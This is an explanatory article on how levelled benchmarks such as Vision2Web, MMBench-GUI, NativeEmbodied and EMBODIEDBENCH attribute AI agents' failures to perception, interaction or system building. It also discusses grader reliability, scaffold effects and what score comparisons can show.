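# Benchmarks with levels, and how they trace an agent's failure to perception, interaction or system building

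## What does it mean to trace an agent's failure to a capability?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, often taking in images as well as text. It reads a screen or a file, acts through software tools, a mouse pointer or a robot arm, then looks at the result and acts again. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with rules for deciding which attempts succeed. The usual result is a single end-to-end score for how often, or how fully, the agent completed whole tasks. This score is good enough for ranking agents but much less useful for finding out why an agent failed. Some benchmarks now arrange their tasks so that the pattern of successes and failures points to the capability the agent lacks.

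Suppose someone asks an agent to build a shop's website from pictures of the pages and a list of what the site must do. The agent produces a product list, a cart and a checkout page. A tester puts a mug in the cart and presses "Pay", but the site neither places the order nor shows an error message. The task scores zero, and there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have misread the design and drawn the "Pay" button as a picture that does nothing when pressed. It may have read the design correctly but linked the button to an address that does not exist. Or each page may work alone, but the interface sends orders in a different format from the one the database uses. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes faults of all three kinds in websites built by agents, including misaligned layouts, dead links and mismatches between interface and database.

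Different causes of failure need very different fixes. Sharper images may help an agent that misreads designs, but they will do nothing for one whose database and interface don't match. Deciding which cause explains a failure is called attribution, and discussing it requires a few terms that the literature uses loosely.

### Agents, graders and levels

An agent is a model plus the software around it, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) includes in the scaffold the system prompt, the tools, how tool output returns to the model and how long conversations are trimmed. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave one model 169 software-repair tasks with little room for text, and changed only how the scaffold shortened old tool output and reacted when work stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Anthropic's guide for developers,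 *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats an agent's score as a score for the model and scaffold together.

A scaffold can also change how an agent fails without much changing how often it fails. In one group of test cases in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the model GLM ran under two scaffolds. Under one, it failed by acting early at a rate of 0.66 and by not acting at all at a rate of 0.01. Under the other, the rates were 0.29 and 0.37. The overall failure rate was nearly the same, so comparing only the totals would miss the scaffold's effect.

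The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output passes, and it can make mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Most of the original failures therefore did not come from the model, and sorting them by missing capability would have wrongly attributed them to it.

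An error is a wrong intermediate output, while a failure is a task the agent does not complete. An agent that mistypes a command, reads the error message and corrects itself has made an error but may still succeed. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, ignores errors that the agent corrects and labels each run by the first subtask that went wrong (it uses the word "failure" for that subtask). It uses the first one because early mistakes spread. If the agent fetches the wrong data at the start, every later step is wrong too, and the symptom a tester sees may appear many steps after the cause.

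A level is a group of benchmark tasks meant to demand a stated set of capabilities. A stage is a part of the agent's work where a fault can arise. Designers often build levels to match stages, so that easy tasks require only reading a picture and hard ones involve every stage. But an agent can misread a picture when building a whole shop as well as when copying a single page, so a failure on a top-level task is not necessarily a fault in system building.

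### Perceptual, interactive and system-level faults

An agent makes a perceptual error when it misreads its input. In web development, it might copy a three-column design as two columns, or put one product's photograph under another's name. In computer use, where an agent works with ordinary software through screenshots and clicks, much of perception is grounding, which means linking a description such as "the save button" to the right place on the screen. A household robot that reaches for the salt when its owner wanted sugar has also made a perceptual error.

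Even within this one stage, a wrong click can mean that the model failed to find the right element or that it misunderstood the instruction. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) gave nineteen models screenshots with instructions that depend on a spatial relation, such as left or right of a given element. Each item had a correct target and a decoy that would be correct if the relation changed. The models clicked on neither in 60–92% of items. When they clicked on one of the two, they chose the target 82–90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearness and order in a list, but did no better than chance for "inside" and for partly hidden elements. So most of the misses came from not finding the candidates, and relatively few from misunderstanding the words. The models are at least a generation old, but the ambiguity of a wrong click does not depend on their age.

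Sometimes the model never receives the detail it needs. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an architectural drawing more than 11,000 pixels wide. To fit one model's limit, the software shrinks the drawing until a symbol 74 pixels across measures about 13 pixels. That is 40% of the width of a single visual token, the smallest patch of an image that the model takes in. The failure could be attributed to the model's perception or to the scaffold that sent the drawing whole. The distinction matters to a developer because cutting the drawing into pieces costs far less than training a new model.

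Interactive faults are errors in acting or in tracking what an action did. On a website, a menu might open but not close, or a link might lead nowhere. A computer-use agent might type a date into the correct field and carry on even though the form rejected it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on computers and in robot bodies, gives the example of a robot's grasp that looks correct but is unstable.

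System-level faults arise when the parts have to work together. For example, the shop's checkout accepts an order that never appears in the customer's account. A computer-use agent moves figures from an invoice to a spreadsheet, corrects one, then emails the copy it saved before the correction. A robot closes the refrigerator before putting the milk in. Chen and colleagues point out that in long household tasks, a valid action can fail because it comes at the wrong moment.

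"System-level" here refers to the product or the task, not the test infrastructure. If a test server crashes halfway through the shop task, the agent may well score zero, but that score is not evidence that it cannot make a database work with an interface. Other papers use similar terms differently. *TRAIL* (2025), a classification of agent errors, has an area called "system execution" alongside reasoning and planning, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for runtime errors that occur when an agent calls a tool.

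The boundaries between the stages are not sharp. A dead link, for example, can come from careless wiring or from misreading a picture of the menu. The work can also be divided in other ways, such as the five functions Chen and colleagues use (perceiving, anticipating, planning, acting and verifying). The three stages are coarse but convenient, and they suit tasks in which an agent has to read, operate and assemble something.

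### Having a capability and showing it

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails from anxiety. According to the paper, researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to cases like the first, readily suspecting that a good score overstates a model's competence but rarely considering that a bad score might understate it.

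A good score can mislead, because an agent can complete a task that seems to require perception without perceiving the relevant thing. *EVIDENT* (2026) compares how often computer-use agents complete a task with how often they complete it based on evidence on the screen. The two rates are close when the words of the request match a visible label, but they diverge when the agent has to infer an unstated condition or read an icon, a colour or a layout.

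A test can also hide an ability that the agent has, often because of the form of the answer. Companies that serve models may shrink a large screenshot before the model sees it. The model then gives a button's coordinates in the smaller image, and if the grader applies them to the original, a correct click lands in the wrong place. Jahin and Parvez resized the images themselves and converted the answers back to the original scale. For Claude Sonnet on one existing benchmark, this conversion was necessary in 1,297 of 1,581 records. Without it, the results would have made the model's perception look very poor.

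Instructions can do similar damage. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 small file-handling tasks with a two-line prompt, and it passed 95.8% of them. Cho then added a four-step procedure and a list of permitted files, and the pass rate fell to 58.3%. All ten failures were format violations, meaning the grader could not parse the output in the required format. The model still passed every task that involved editing files. Cho suspects that long instructions lead the model to narrate its work instead of just giving the answer. The study is small, uses an old model and ran each task only once, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But it makes the right comparison, because the same model had passed nearly all of the same tasks with the shorter prompt.

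Without such a comparison, the claim that the model can really do the task is unsupported. There are other ways to make the comparison. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work testing whether base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, can track another person's false belief. A base model may be unable to answer in the required form but still assign a higher probability to the correct ending than to the wrong one.

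### Four sources of evidence

Comparing levels is the method that takes the least work once a suitable benchmark exists. If an agent copies single pages well but does badly as soon as the pages must link, it is reasonable to suspect interaction. How reliable this inference is depends on the spacing of the levels, because harder tasks usually add conditions to satisfy and longer instructions as well as the new capability. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, only 15 had a measure that linked performance to a specific capability. The other 49 reported outcomes, sometimes with extras such as cost or progress.

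An experimenter can also give the agent the correct output for one part of the work and run the agent again (oracle replacement). When Jahin and Parvez marked the two candidate elements on the screenshot, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%. The marks do part of the task for the model, so the gain is an upper limit on its skill at choosing between candidates, but it is still direct evidence that finding the candidates was the main obstacle.

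A failed run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. People can read transcripts closely, but not thousands of them. For *EverydayBench* (2026), researchers read 100 cases in which agents had lost points and grouped the reasons into types. A model then sorted the same cases into those types and agreed with the human label on 92. Agreement might be lower on new cases, since the types came from these 100. Transcripts can also reveal problems that no test was designed to find. Automated reading of logs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) exposed a data leak in one scaffold, and the researchers discarded that scaffold's results.

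Statistical models estimate which skills an agent has from the whole table of passes and failures. The analyst states which skills each task requires, and the model allows for slips (wrong answers despite having the skills) and guesses (right answers without them). Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, fitted two such models to the same answers from seven language models. Many of the answers on film recommendation were wrong. One statistical model could attribute these errors only to weak social reasoning, while the other also included world knowledge and attributed more of the errors to that. The difference in diagnosis came entirely from the analysts' assumptions.

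### Who uses the answer

Developers want to know what to fix. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if an agent plans well but completes few tasks, the bottleneck is probably in the engineering that carries out the plans. The effort a repair takes varies greatly with the diagnosis. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that agents have trouble reading scanned bills and often fail to convert work into office formats such as docx and pptx. A better conversion tool might fix many of the format problems in a week, but developers may have to wait for a better model to fix the trouble with scanned bills.

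Evaluators want to know how close a model is to an ability that matters, such as doing a skilled job unaided or breaking into a computer network. Attributing a failure to the wrong cause makes them misjudge the distance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, one scaffold trailed two others by 8 to 9 percentage points with a particular model, and the deficit was associated with answers that hit the output limit and that the scaffold did not continue. If an evaluator attributes the deficit to weak programming, the ability seems some way off. But if the cut-off answers are the real cause, someone could recover the lost points by changing the scaffold, without a new model. When the ability is dangerous, an evaluator who wrongly blames weak programming will give the warning too late.

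## How does a three-level benchmark for building websites work?

Vision2Web is a benchmark whose tasks are meant to show where an agent failed, so that nobody has to guess from a total score. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. As in the shop example, the agent receives pictures of a website and has to build the site. He and colleagues name "capability disentanglement" as a design principle, intended to allow "explicit failure attribution across development stages". They try to achieve this with three levels of task. At the easiest level, the agent copies a single page that only has to look right. At the next, it builds several pages that link together, and at the hardest, it builds a complete site with a database behind it.

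Earlier benchmarks covered parts of this range. Design2Code tests whether a model can turn a picture of one page into code. WebGen-Bench requires whole websites but describes them only in words, and SWE-bench has agents repair a reported fault in existing software. An agent's scores on the three are hard to compare because the work, the inputs and the grading all differ. Vision2Web keeps the same kind of work throughout but becomes more demanding at each level.

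### From a picture to a running site

Each of the 100 static webpage tasks comes with three pictures, called prototypes, that show how the page should look on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone. The agent also gets the size of each screen and a folder of images, icons, videos and fonts. It must write a single page whose layout changes to match the prototype for each screen size. The grade depends only on the page's appearance, not on whether its buttons work.

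The 66 interactive frontend tasks (the frontend is the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser) each involve several pages. The agent gets about six prototypes and roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text on how the pages relate. One task is to build a website for an air-conditioning and electrical firm, with a drop-down menu of services, a blog, reviews and a contact form. The menus and links have to work, and the pages have to look like parts of one site.

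For the 27 full-stack tasks, the agent gets eight or nine prototypes and a structured requirements document of about 4,300 tokens. One document describes a forum for Airbnb hosts. Visitors log in with a phone number, only logged-in users can post, readers can filter posts by tag, and each profile shows how many posts and replies its owner has written. The agent has to design a database and fill it with realistic data, write the server and the interface, connect the two, and document what it built.

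At every level, the agent works in an isolated container with a terminal, file access and the usual programming tools. It must provide a script that starts the site, and it gets up to three attempts. If the site still produces errors or takes more than ten minutes to start, the deployment counts as a failure. He and colleagues allow the extra attempts to have more results to analyse, which makes sense for a diagnostic benchmark because an evaluator can't learn anything about the menus or database of a site that never starts.

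The levels are only roughly cumulative. The designers intend each level to demand everything the one below does, plus something new, but they list the three screen sizes as a requirement for static pages alone. An agent could therefore apparently build a perfect frontend without ever adapting a page to a phone. Task size also increases along with the capability under test. The average task has 3 prototypes and no functional tests at the first level, 5.9 prototypes and 7.5 tests at the second, and 8.5 prototypes and 28.2 tests at the third. As a result, the 27 full-stack sites account for about 60% of the benchmark's 1,255 tests.

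### Choosing the websites

The tasks imitate real websites, which He and colleagues took from the validation set of C4, a large public collection of text from web pages. They wanted to avoid popular sites, since a model that saw a site's code in training might reproduce it from memory. This probably helps with the pages of small firms, but other collections may well contain the same pages, and one of the sites, Airbnb's forum, is fairly well known.

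An automatic filter first analysed each page's structure and discarded pages with very simple layouts, malformed code or too little content, which left 63,515 websites. A vision-language model then scored these for design and for how much a visitor could do on them, leaving 7,391. People picked the final tasks based on how consistent each site was across screen sizes, how hard it would be to build and how rich its interactions were, and they kept a balance between types of site.

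Even the lowest level, static pages, is difficult. These pages contain 1,385 HTML tags on average (the labels that mark each element of a page), compared with 251 in the hard version of Design2Code, and the tags nest 22 deep instead of 10. An agent that scores low on these pages may still copy an ordinary page well.

### Grading a finished site

Two agents can build the same forum in different programming languages, with different file names and database tables. This rules out the usual unit tests, which call particular pieces of code and check what they return. Instead, another agent can test the site by using it as a visitor would. He and colleagues point out that an agent with a loose instruction such as "test the login function" tends to stray from the task, and the results are hard to reproduce. They therefore write down in advance what the testing agent should do, but leave it to find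 the right buttons on each site.

The tests for a site form a graph. Each node is one check, together with the actions that bring the site into the state the check needs. An arrow from one node to another means the later check depends on the earlier one or shares its state. For instance, a tester can't check the contents of a cart before putting something in it. The graph is divided into workflows, which are sequences of nodes that a tester can carry out in a single browser session. Together the workflows cover every node. Human experts drafted the workflows, the coding agent Claude Code turned the drafts into detailed steps and suggested missing edge cases, and human reviewers removed redundant or ambiguous checks.

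A functional node has three parts, ⟨O, A, V⟩, where O is the objective, A is a list of guided actions and V is a list of conditions that must hold afterwards. In one workflow for the Airbnb forum, the tester logs in with the number 12345678 and opens the page for writing a post. It types "Test topic" as the title, chooses "Homes" from a menu, selects a sub-topic and checks that all of this appears on the screen. It then presses "Submit" with the body still empty, and the submission must fail with an error message about the missing text. The tester then writes some text and submits again, and the site must show the new post with the right title and content.

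The tester in the original system was GLM-4.6V, a vision-language model that looked at screenshots and clicked, typed or scrolled. Zhipu makes GLM-4.6V but made none of the eight models in the main experiments. At each node, the tester received that node's three parts, along with the objectives and actions of all earlier nodes in the workflow. The guided actions also prevent false passes. Without them, a tester that couldn't find the "Post" button might reach the writing page by an unintended route and pass a site that an ordinary visitor couldn't use. The functional score is the percentage of functional nodes that pass.

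A visual node contains only a prototype. When the tester reaches one, a second vision-language model, the judge, compares the prototype with a screenshot of the page. It divides the page into blocks, such as a header or a row of products, and scores each block 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A block gets 0.75 if it is less than two pixels out of place, 0.5 if it is roughly in position but noticeably misaligned, and 0 if it is missing. The page's score is the average of its block scores, and a level's visual score is the average across all its prototypes, on a scale of 0 to 100. The scoring is strict, so a page that most visitors would recognise at once can score only 50.

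If the tester browses the shop's products, fills a cart and checks out in one long test, a broken product list stops it before it reaches the checkout. The checkout then fails its tests even if it works. This is called masking, because a fault in one part hides the state of another. To avoid this, He and colleagues put browsing, the cart and the checkout into separate workflows. Tests that use the same page stay together, because reopening the page for each of them would waste time.

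Separate workflows reduce masking but cannot remove it. The forum workflow begins with a login, so if the login doesn't work, the tester cannot reach the form for writing posts, even if the form itself works. Every other workflow that needs a logged-in user fails for the same reason. An evaluator who only counts failed nodes will therefore count this one fault many times.

A later change to the grading may help with this. He and colleagues moved functional testing to Claude Code on 15 June 2026. Claude Code operates the site through a command-line browser tool and marks each test as passed, failed or blocked. In ordinary software testing, "blocked" means that another problem kept the tester from running the test. If it means the same here, the label distinguishes a checkout that doesn't work from one the tester couldn't reach. The change also makes it unsafe to compare functional scores from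 before and after that date.

### How reliable are the graders?

He and colleagues checked the original functional grader by having people examine all 250 nodes in about 100 workflows sampled from 64 tasks. The grader had judged 218 nodes (87.2%) correctly. That is accurate enough for a score averaged over hundreds of nodes, but about one verdict in eight was wrong, so a single failed node is weak evidence of a fault on the site.

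Wrong verdicts can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose the grader has the same 12.8% error rate on good nodes as on bad ones. A site that truly passes a share *p* of its tests then scores 0.128 + 0.744*p* on average, and a true gap of ten points between two models shrinks to about seven.

The visual judge's rankings of pages were compared with people's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Over 100 prototypes, the correlation between the judge and people averaged 0.66, compared with 0.78 between one person and another. The judge's median correlation was 0.80, so it agreed closely with people on most pages, and some large disagreements lowered the average.

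The judge in the main experiments was Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models under test and might have favoured its own pages. A further check reduces this concern, at least for rankings. Four judges from different companies, one of them Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescored 567 prototypes from a newer set of models. Their absolute scores differed, but all four ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, followed by GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and, in last place, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

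He and colleagues also replaced GLM-4.6V with GPT-5 mini as the functional grader on full-stack tasks. The overall score barely changed, from 31.36 to 31.67, but individual models' scores changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.0 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.1 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.7. The overall scores are close partly because these changes cancel out. The models' ranking stayed the same, but they were at least ten points apart, so only a much worse grader would have changed it.

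### Scores at each level

The main experiments used models that are now about a year old or older. These are the results for four of them under OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. Scores under the other scaffold, Claude Code, differ somewhat.

| Model | Static pages, visual | Frontends, visual | Frontends, functional | Full-stack, visual | Full-stack, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
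| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 38.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 23.9 | 61.4 | 18.3 | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.4 | 59.0 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 29.7 | 40.7 | 11.7 | 22.6 |

Both kinds of score fall as the levels rise, but by very different amounts. Among the four models, skill at copying a page was evidently a poor guide to how well a model could build a working site. Gemini 3 Pro made the best static pages and the worst full-stack sites. GPT-5 made the worst static pages, but its full-stack sites passed about half of their functional tests, second only to Claude Opus 4.5's.

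The visual and functional scores also need to be kept separate. On full-stack sites, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are within three points of each other on appearance, but GPT-5 passes twice as many functional tests. On frontends, their averages are close (43.2 and 45.7), although Sonnet's pages look clearly better and GPT-5's pages work slightly more often.

Sites that never started account for part of the gap between those two models on full-stack tasks. All 27 of GPT-5's sites ran, but only 18 of Sonnet's did. If every test on a site that didn't start counts as a failure, and the tests are spread fairly evenly over the sites, then Sonnet passed about 36% of the tests on the sites that ran. GPT-5 passed 49.7%, so failed starts explain a little under half of the gap.

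Within the static level, scores fall as the screen gets smaller. Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.3 on desktop layouts, 55.8 on tablet and 48.3 on phone, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.9, 53.7 and 47.7. Because the website stays the same, this comparison is cleaner than one between levels. Agents also did worse on larger and denser prototypes. He and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity to process complex images, but software that shrinks tall images before the model receives them could produce the same pattern.

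Differences between types of website are harder to interpret. He and colleagues write that online business tools, such as customer databases and task managers, "consistently yield the weakest results". This holds for Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 39.9% of functional tests on business tools and at least 60% on every other type. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 42.8% on business tools, compared with 16.1% on content sites and 14.3% on shops and other transaction sites. Only five of the 27 full-stack tasks are business tools, so one or two sites that fail to start could reverse the order.

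### Which functions break

The functional tests on full-stack sites are also labeled by what they test, which is a finer division than the levels. The numbers are percentages of tests passed, again under OpenHands.

| Kind of test | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 66.3 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| Login and permissions | 61.8 | 60.0 | 25.5 |
| On-screen feedback | 56.4 | 30.8 | 23.1 |
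| Search, filters and sorting | 55.6 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Forms | 49.2 | 56.8 | 23.7 |
| Creating, reading, updating and deleting records | 43.6 | 35.9 | 20.5 |
| State management | 43.2 | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| Files and media | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

He and colleagues conclude that agents are most reliable at navigation and login, and weakest where a site has to remember something or pass data between its parts. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this conclusion well. Those for GPT-5 fit less well, because its lowest score apart from files is for on-screen feedback, which need not involve stored data. The three scores for files deserve little weight, because they are all multiples of one sixth and the category may therefore contain as few as six tests.

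Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores low on every kind of test, between 16% and 26% on all but files. A third of its sites never started, and a site that doesn't start fails tests of every kind. The breakdown is much more informative for an agent whose sites mostly run.

### Three kinds of failure

He and colleagues also describe representative failures at each level. They do not count these cases, so their analysis shows what can go wrong but not how often.

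On static pages, agents get visual details such as size, colour and alignment wrong, especially where similar elements repeat in a regular arrangement. They also rely too much on file names when choosing pictures. An agent can place "red-mug.jpg" correctly without looking at the photograph, but it has to look at a file called "img-042.jpg", and it tends to make more mistakes with names like this. A good visual score can therefore reflect helpful file names as well as perception.

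When a task has several pages, agents usually reproduce the home page reasonably well and do worse on the rest. Parts of those pages are missing or misplaced, controls do nothing and links don't work. He and colleagues classify all of these as failures of "cross-module visual understanding". This label implies a perceptual cause, but the cases don't establish one, since careless coding also produces dead links.

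On full-stack sites, the kinds of faults depend on how strong the agent is. Weaker agents leave out modules or whole pages, or produce sites that crash or never start, so testers can't check whether the parts work together. Stronger agents build nearly complete sites, and their remaining faults are mostly in integration: the database doesn't keep the data it should, requests go to the wrong address on the server, or the interface and the server hold inconsistent data. A stronger agent may therefore show more integration faults than a weaker one, because its sites work well enough for these faults to appear. If a developer switches to a better model and starts seeing such faults, that doesn't show that the new model is worse at integration.

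Agents of all strengths tend to build the ordinary case and omit the exceptions. On the forum, for example, an agent might handle a normal post correctly but also accept an empty one. This weakness does not fit neatly under perception, interaction or system building, because the agent may have read the document correctly and connected every part but still not have done everything on the list.

### Later scores

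He and colleagues run an official leaderboard in seasons. Developers submit the code their agents wrote, and the maintainers grade it with that season's tester and judge. They plan to update both graders every quarter. Scores within a season should be comparable, but a rise from one season to the next could come from better agents or from different graders. Regrading some old submissions with the new graders would separate the two.

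Laboratories also publish their own scores, which have risen substantially. Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, reports an average of 62.9 over the three levels for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that is small by current standards. Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 45.0 in the same comparison.

The small model's average of 62.9 is about ten points above the 52.7 that Claude Opus 4.5, the best agent in the main experiments, averaged under OpenHands, but Qwen used Claude Code as the scaffold and GPT-5.4 as the judge, and either could explain some of the gap. The progress within the Qwen family is much clearer. Qwen3-VL-32B, a slightly larger model, scored zero on all three levels under OpenHands in the original experiments, and no plausible change of scaffold or judge would explain a rise from zero to 62.9. Qwen reports only the average, so it is unclear how much of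 the gain came from better-looking pages and how much from sites that work.

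## In what other ways can a benchmark arrange its levels?

The task, the input and the number of tests all change from one level of Vision2Web to the next, so any of them could explain a lower score. Other benchmarks vary something else between levels, such as the skill under test, the number of skills a task combines or the information the agent receives. What stays the same between two levels largely determines what an evaluator can learn by comparing them.

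### Skill tests before whole tasks

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests skills first and whole tasks afterwards. This order seems sensible, because a person who can't find the right button on a screen is unlikely to book a flight on it. The benchmark has 8,123 tasks on computers, phones and the web, in four levels. At the first level, the agent answers multiple-choice questions about a screenshot. At the second, it reads a description of one element and gives the coordinates of a point inside that element. Half of these descriptions mention how the element looks or where it is, and the other half only what it is for. The third level has 719 tasks that each use a single application, and the fourth has 248 that involve several. In one of these, the agent looks up when and where a 2023 conference took place, then enters the conference in a calendar on the same date in 2090.

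The first two levels draw on the same set of screenshots, so researchers can check whether a model that understands a screen can also point to things on it. The upper levels use different screens, and most of their tasks come from four older benchmarks and run live in virtual machines. If a model does well at the second level and badly at the third, the change in software may be part of the reason, along with the need to plan and act. It is better to compare models with one another and see whether those that do badly on a skill test also do badly on whole tasks.

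Four models were tested on all four levels. The first column of scores is for the easy questions, and the last two give the percentage of tasks completed within 50 steps.

| Model | Questions about screenshots | Clicking the right element | Tasks in one application | Tasks in several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 2.9 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 39.1 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 41.8 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
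| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 40.2 | 74.3 | 25.3 | 8.0 |

These models are well over a year old, so their scores don't show how current agents perform, but the pattern is still informative. Success on tasks in a single application roughly follows the clicking score and has little to do with the question score. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained to operate screens, completed the most tasks even though it was nearly the worst at answering questions. A model evidently doesn't need to be good at multiple-choice questions about a screenshot to operate the screen. Wang and colleagues put the questions first because they regard understanding the screen as a prerequisite for everything else, which may still be true.

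The question scores also use an unusual scale. The published formula multiplies each correct answer by (*m* − 1)/*m*, where *m* is the number of options, between four and six. A perfect model would score between 75% and 83%, so the best model's 79% would be close to the maximum. These percentages can't be compared directly with the clicking scores in the next column.

The stronger evidence that grounding limits success comes from changing one part of the agent. A computer-use agent can divide its work between a planner, which decides what to do next, and a grounder, which finds the place to click. When GPT-4o did both jobs, the agent completed 9.4% of the single-application tasks. When a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, replaced it as the grounder, the agent completed 26.6%. UI-TARS completed 23.0% when it did both jobs. Changing the grounder from GPT-4o to UI-TARS therefore raised the completion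 rate by 17 percentage points, while changing the planner from UI-TARS to GPT-4o raised it by less than 4. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual grounding is "the primary performance bottleneck".

This is convincing for GPT-4o but weaker as a general claim, because the two changes differ in size. GPT-4o clicked the right element in 2.9% of items and UI-TARS-1.5-7B in 64.3%, so the first change replaces a grounder that hardly works with a fairly good one. MMBench-GUI has no level for planning alone, so it is unclear how much better GPT-4o is as a planner. If it is only slightly better, changing the planner could not have gained much.

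Scores as low as 2.9% and 4.7% may also reflect a problem outside the model, possibly the resizing of screenshots that Jahin and Parvez had to correct for. If that happened here, the solution was to convert GPT-4o's coordinates rather than improve its ability to locate things, and replacing the grounder would have hidden that.

A fault in the scaffold affects the last column. UI-TARS-72B-DPO had no command for switching browser tabs, so it could not attempt the 47 web tasks at the top level. Its average of 8.0% matches the results for the separate platforms only if those 47 tasks count as failures. It completed 9.8% of the tasks it attempted. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also lacked the command, but its average leaves out the web tasks.

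Other researchers could not easily settle these questions. In *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further and tested the resulting model on only the first two levels of MMBench-GUI. The task configurations for the upper two levels were not public in January 2026. With only the skill tests, a developer can measure whether training improved clicking but not whether better clicking led to more completed tasks, which is the comparison the levels are meant to provide.

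### Separate probes beside whole tasks

A designer can also split a whole task into the skills it seems to need and write a small test, or probe, for each one. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots in simulated homes. Its benchmark, NativeEmbodied, has 1,085 items. The agent sees a room from its own viewpoint and moves with commands such as "move ahead 0.8 metres" or "rotate left 30 degrees".

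Whole tasks come in three types. In exploration, the agent looks around and answers a question, such as how many ladles are in the room. In search, it finds an object, walks up to it and brings it under a crosshair at the centre of its view. In interaction, it puts one object in or on another, which may require opening a refrigerator first.

The four probes each try to isolate one skill:

- For perception, the agent lists every object in view, with its position and what it is resting on.
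- For alignment, it starts close to a visible object and may only turn or tilt its view until the crosshair is on the object.
- For navigation, it starts in the far corner of the room with the object in sight and has to get within a metre of it.
- For planning, it carries out an interaction task with ready-made commands for walking to things, so that mainly the order of the steps matters.

Across 15 models, perception scores ranged from 67 to 84 out of 100, while success at alignment ranged from 4% to 64%. This gap depends partly on how hard the designers made each probe. A larger crosshair would raise every alignment score without making any model better at aiming. Peng and colleagues also removed items that seemed too easy after a model had attempted each one five times. A low score on one probe and a high score on another are therefore weak evidence about which skill causes whole tasks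 to fail.

Comparing models gives a better indication. Eight of the 15 succeeded on fewer than 13% of alignment items, and none of these eight completed more than 3.3% of searches. The other seven completed between 0% and 35% of searches. We would expect this pattern if search required alignment and other things too. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, succeeded on 36% of alignment items but completed no searches. It also had the lowest navigation score of any commercial model, at 28%.

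Peng and colleagues then tested the connection directly by helping one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one skill at a time during whole tasks. They gave it a written list of the objects in view, a command that aimed the camera at a visible object, a command that moved the model straight to one, or the task already divided into steps. The list of objects made little difference. Help with planning or navigation improved exploration and interaction. Search improved with help in navigation and especially with the aiming command.

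This is much better evidence than the probe scores alone, because it shows that removing a weakness changes the result of the whole task. But it comes from only one model, chosen for its middling scores. A large gain from the aiming command is unsurprising, because a search succeeds when the object is under the crosshair, and the command does that last part for the agent. The small gain from the list of objects is more informative, although a list of what is in view can't help an agent that is facing the wrong way.

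Separate probes can also show that a change helps one skill and harms another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 reasoned before each action, they did better at perception and planning but worse at alignment and navigation. These effects would partly cancel in an average over all the probes.

### Checking whether a level needs vision

*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combines high-level and low-level tasks, but its labels refer to the commands available to the agent. In the high-level tasks, a single command such as "find an apple" triggers a series of movements. In the low-level tasks, the agent moves in small steps or sets seven numbers that control the position, rotation and grip of a robot arm. The benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four environments, with two environments at each level.

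Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on all four environments with images and again with text alone.

| Environment | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| Household tasks, EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| Robot arm | 28.9 | 16.2 |

Without images, GPT-4o lost most of its ability to navigate and nearly half of its success with the robot arm, but did about as well as before on household tasks. In those tasks a robot has to find things in a kitchen, but the simulator handles much of the search. It carries out "find an apple" by itself, and in EB-ALFRED it also gives the agent text feedback on whether each action worked and why it may have failed. A poor score on the household tasks is therefore little evidence of poor perception.

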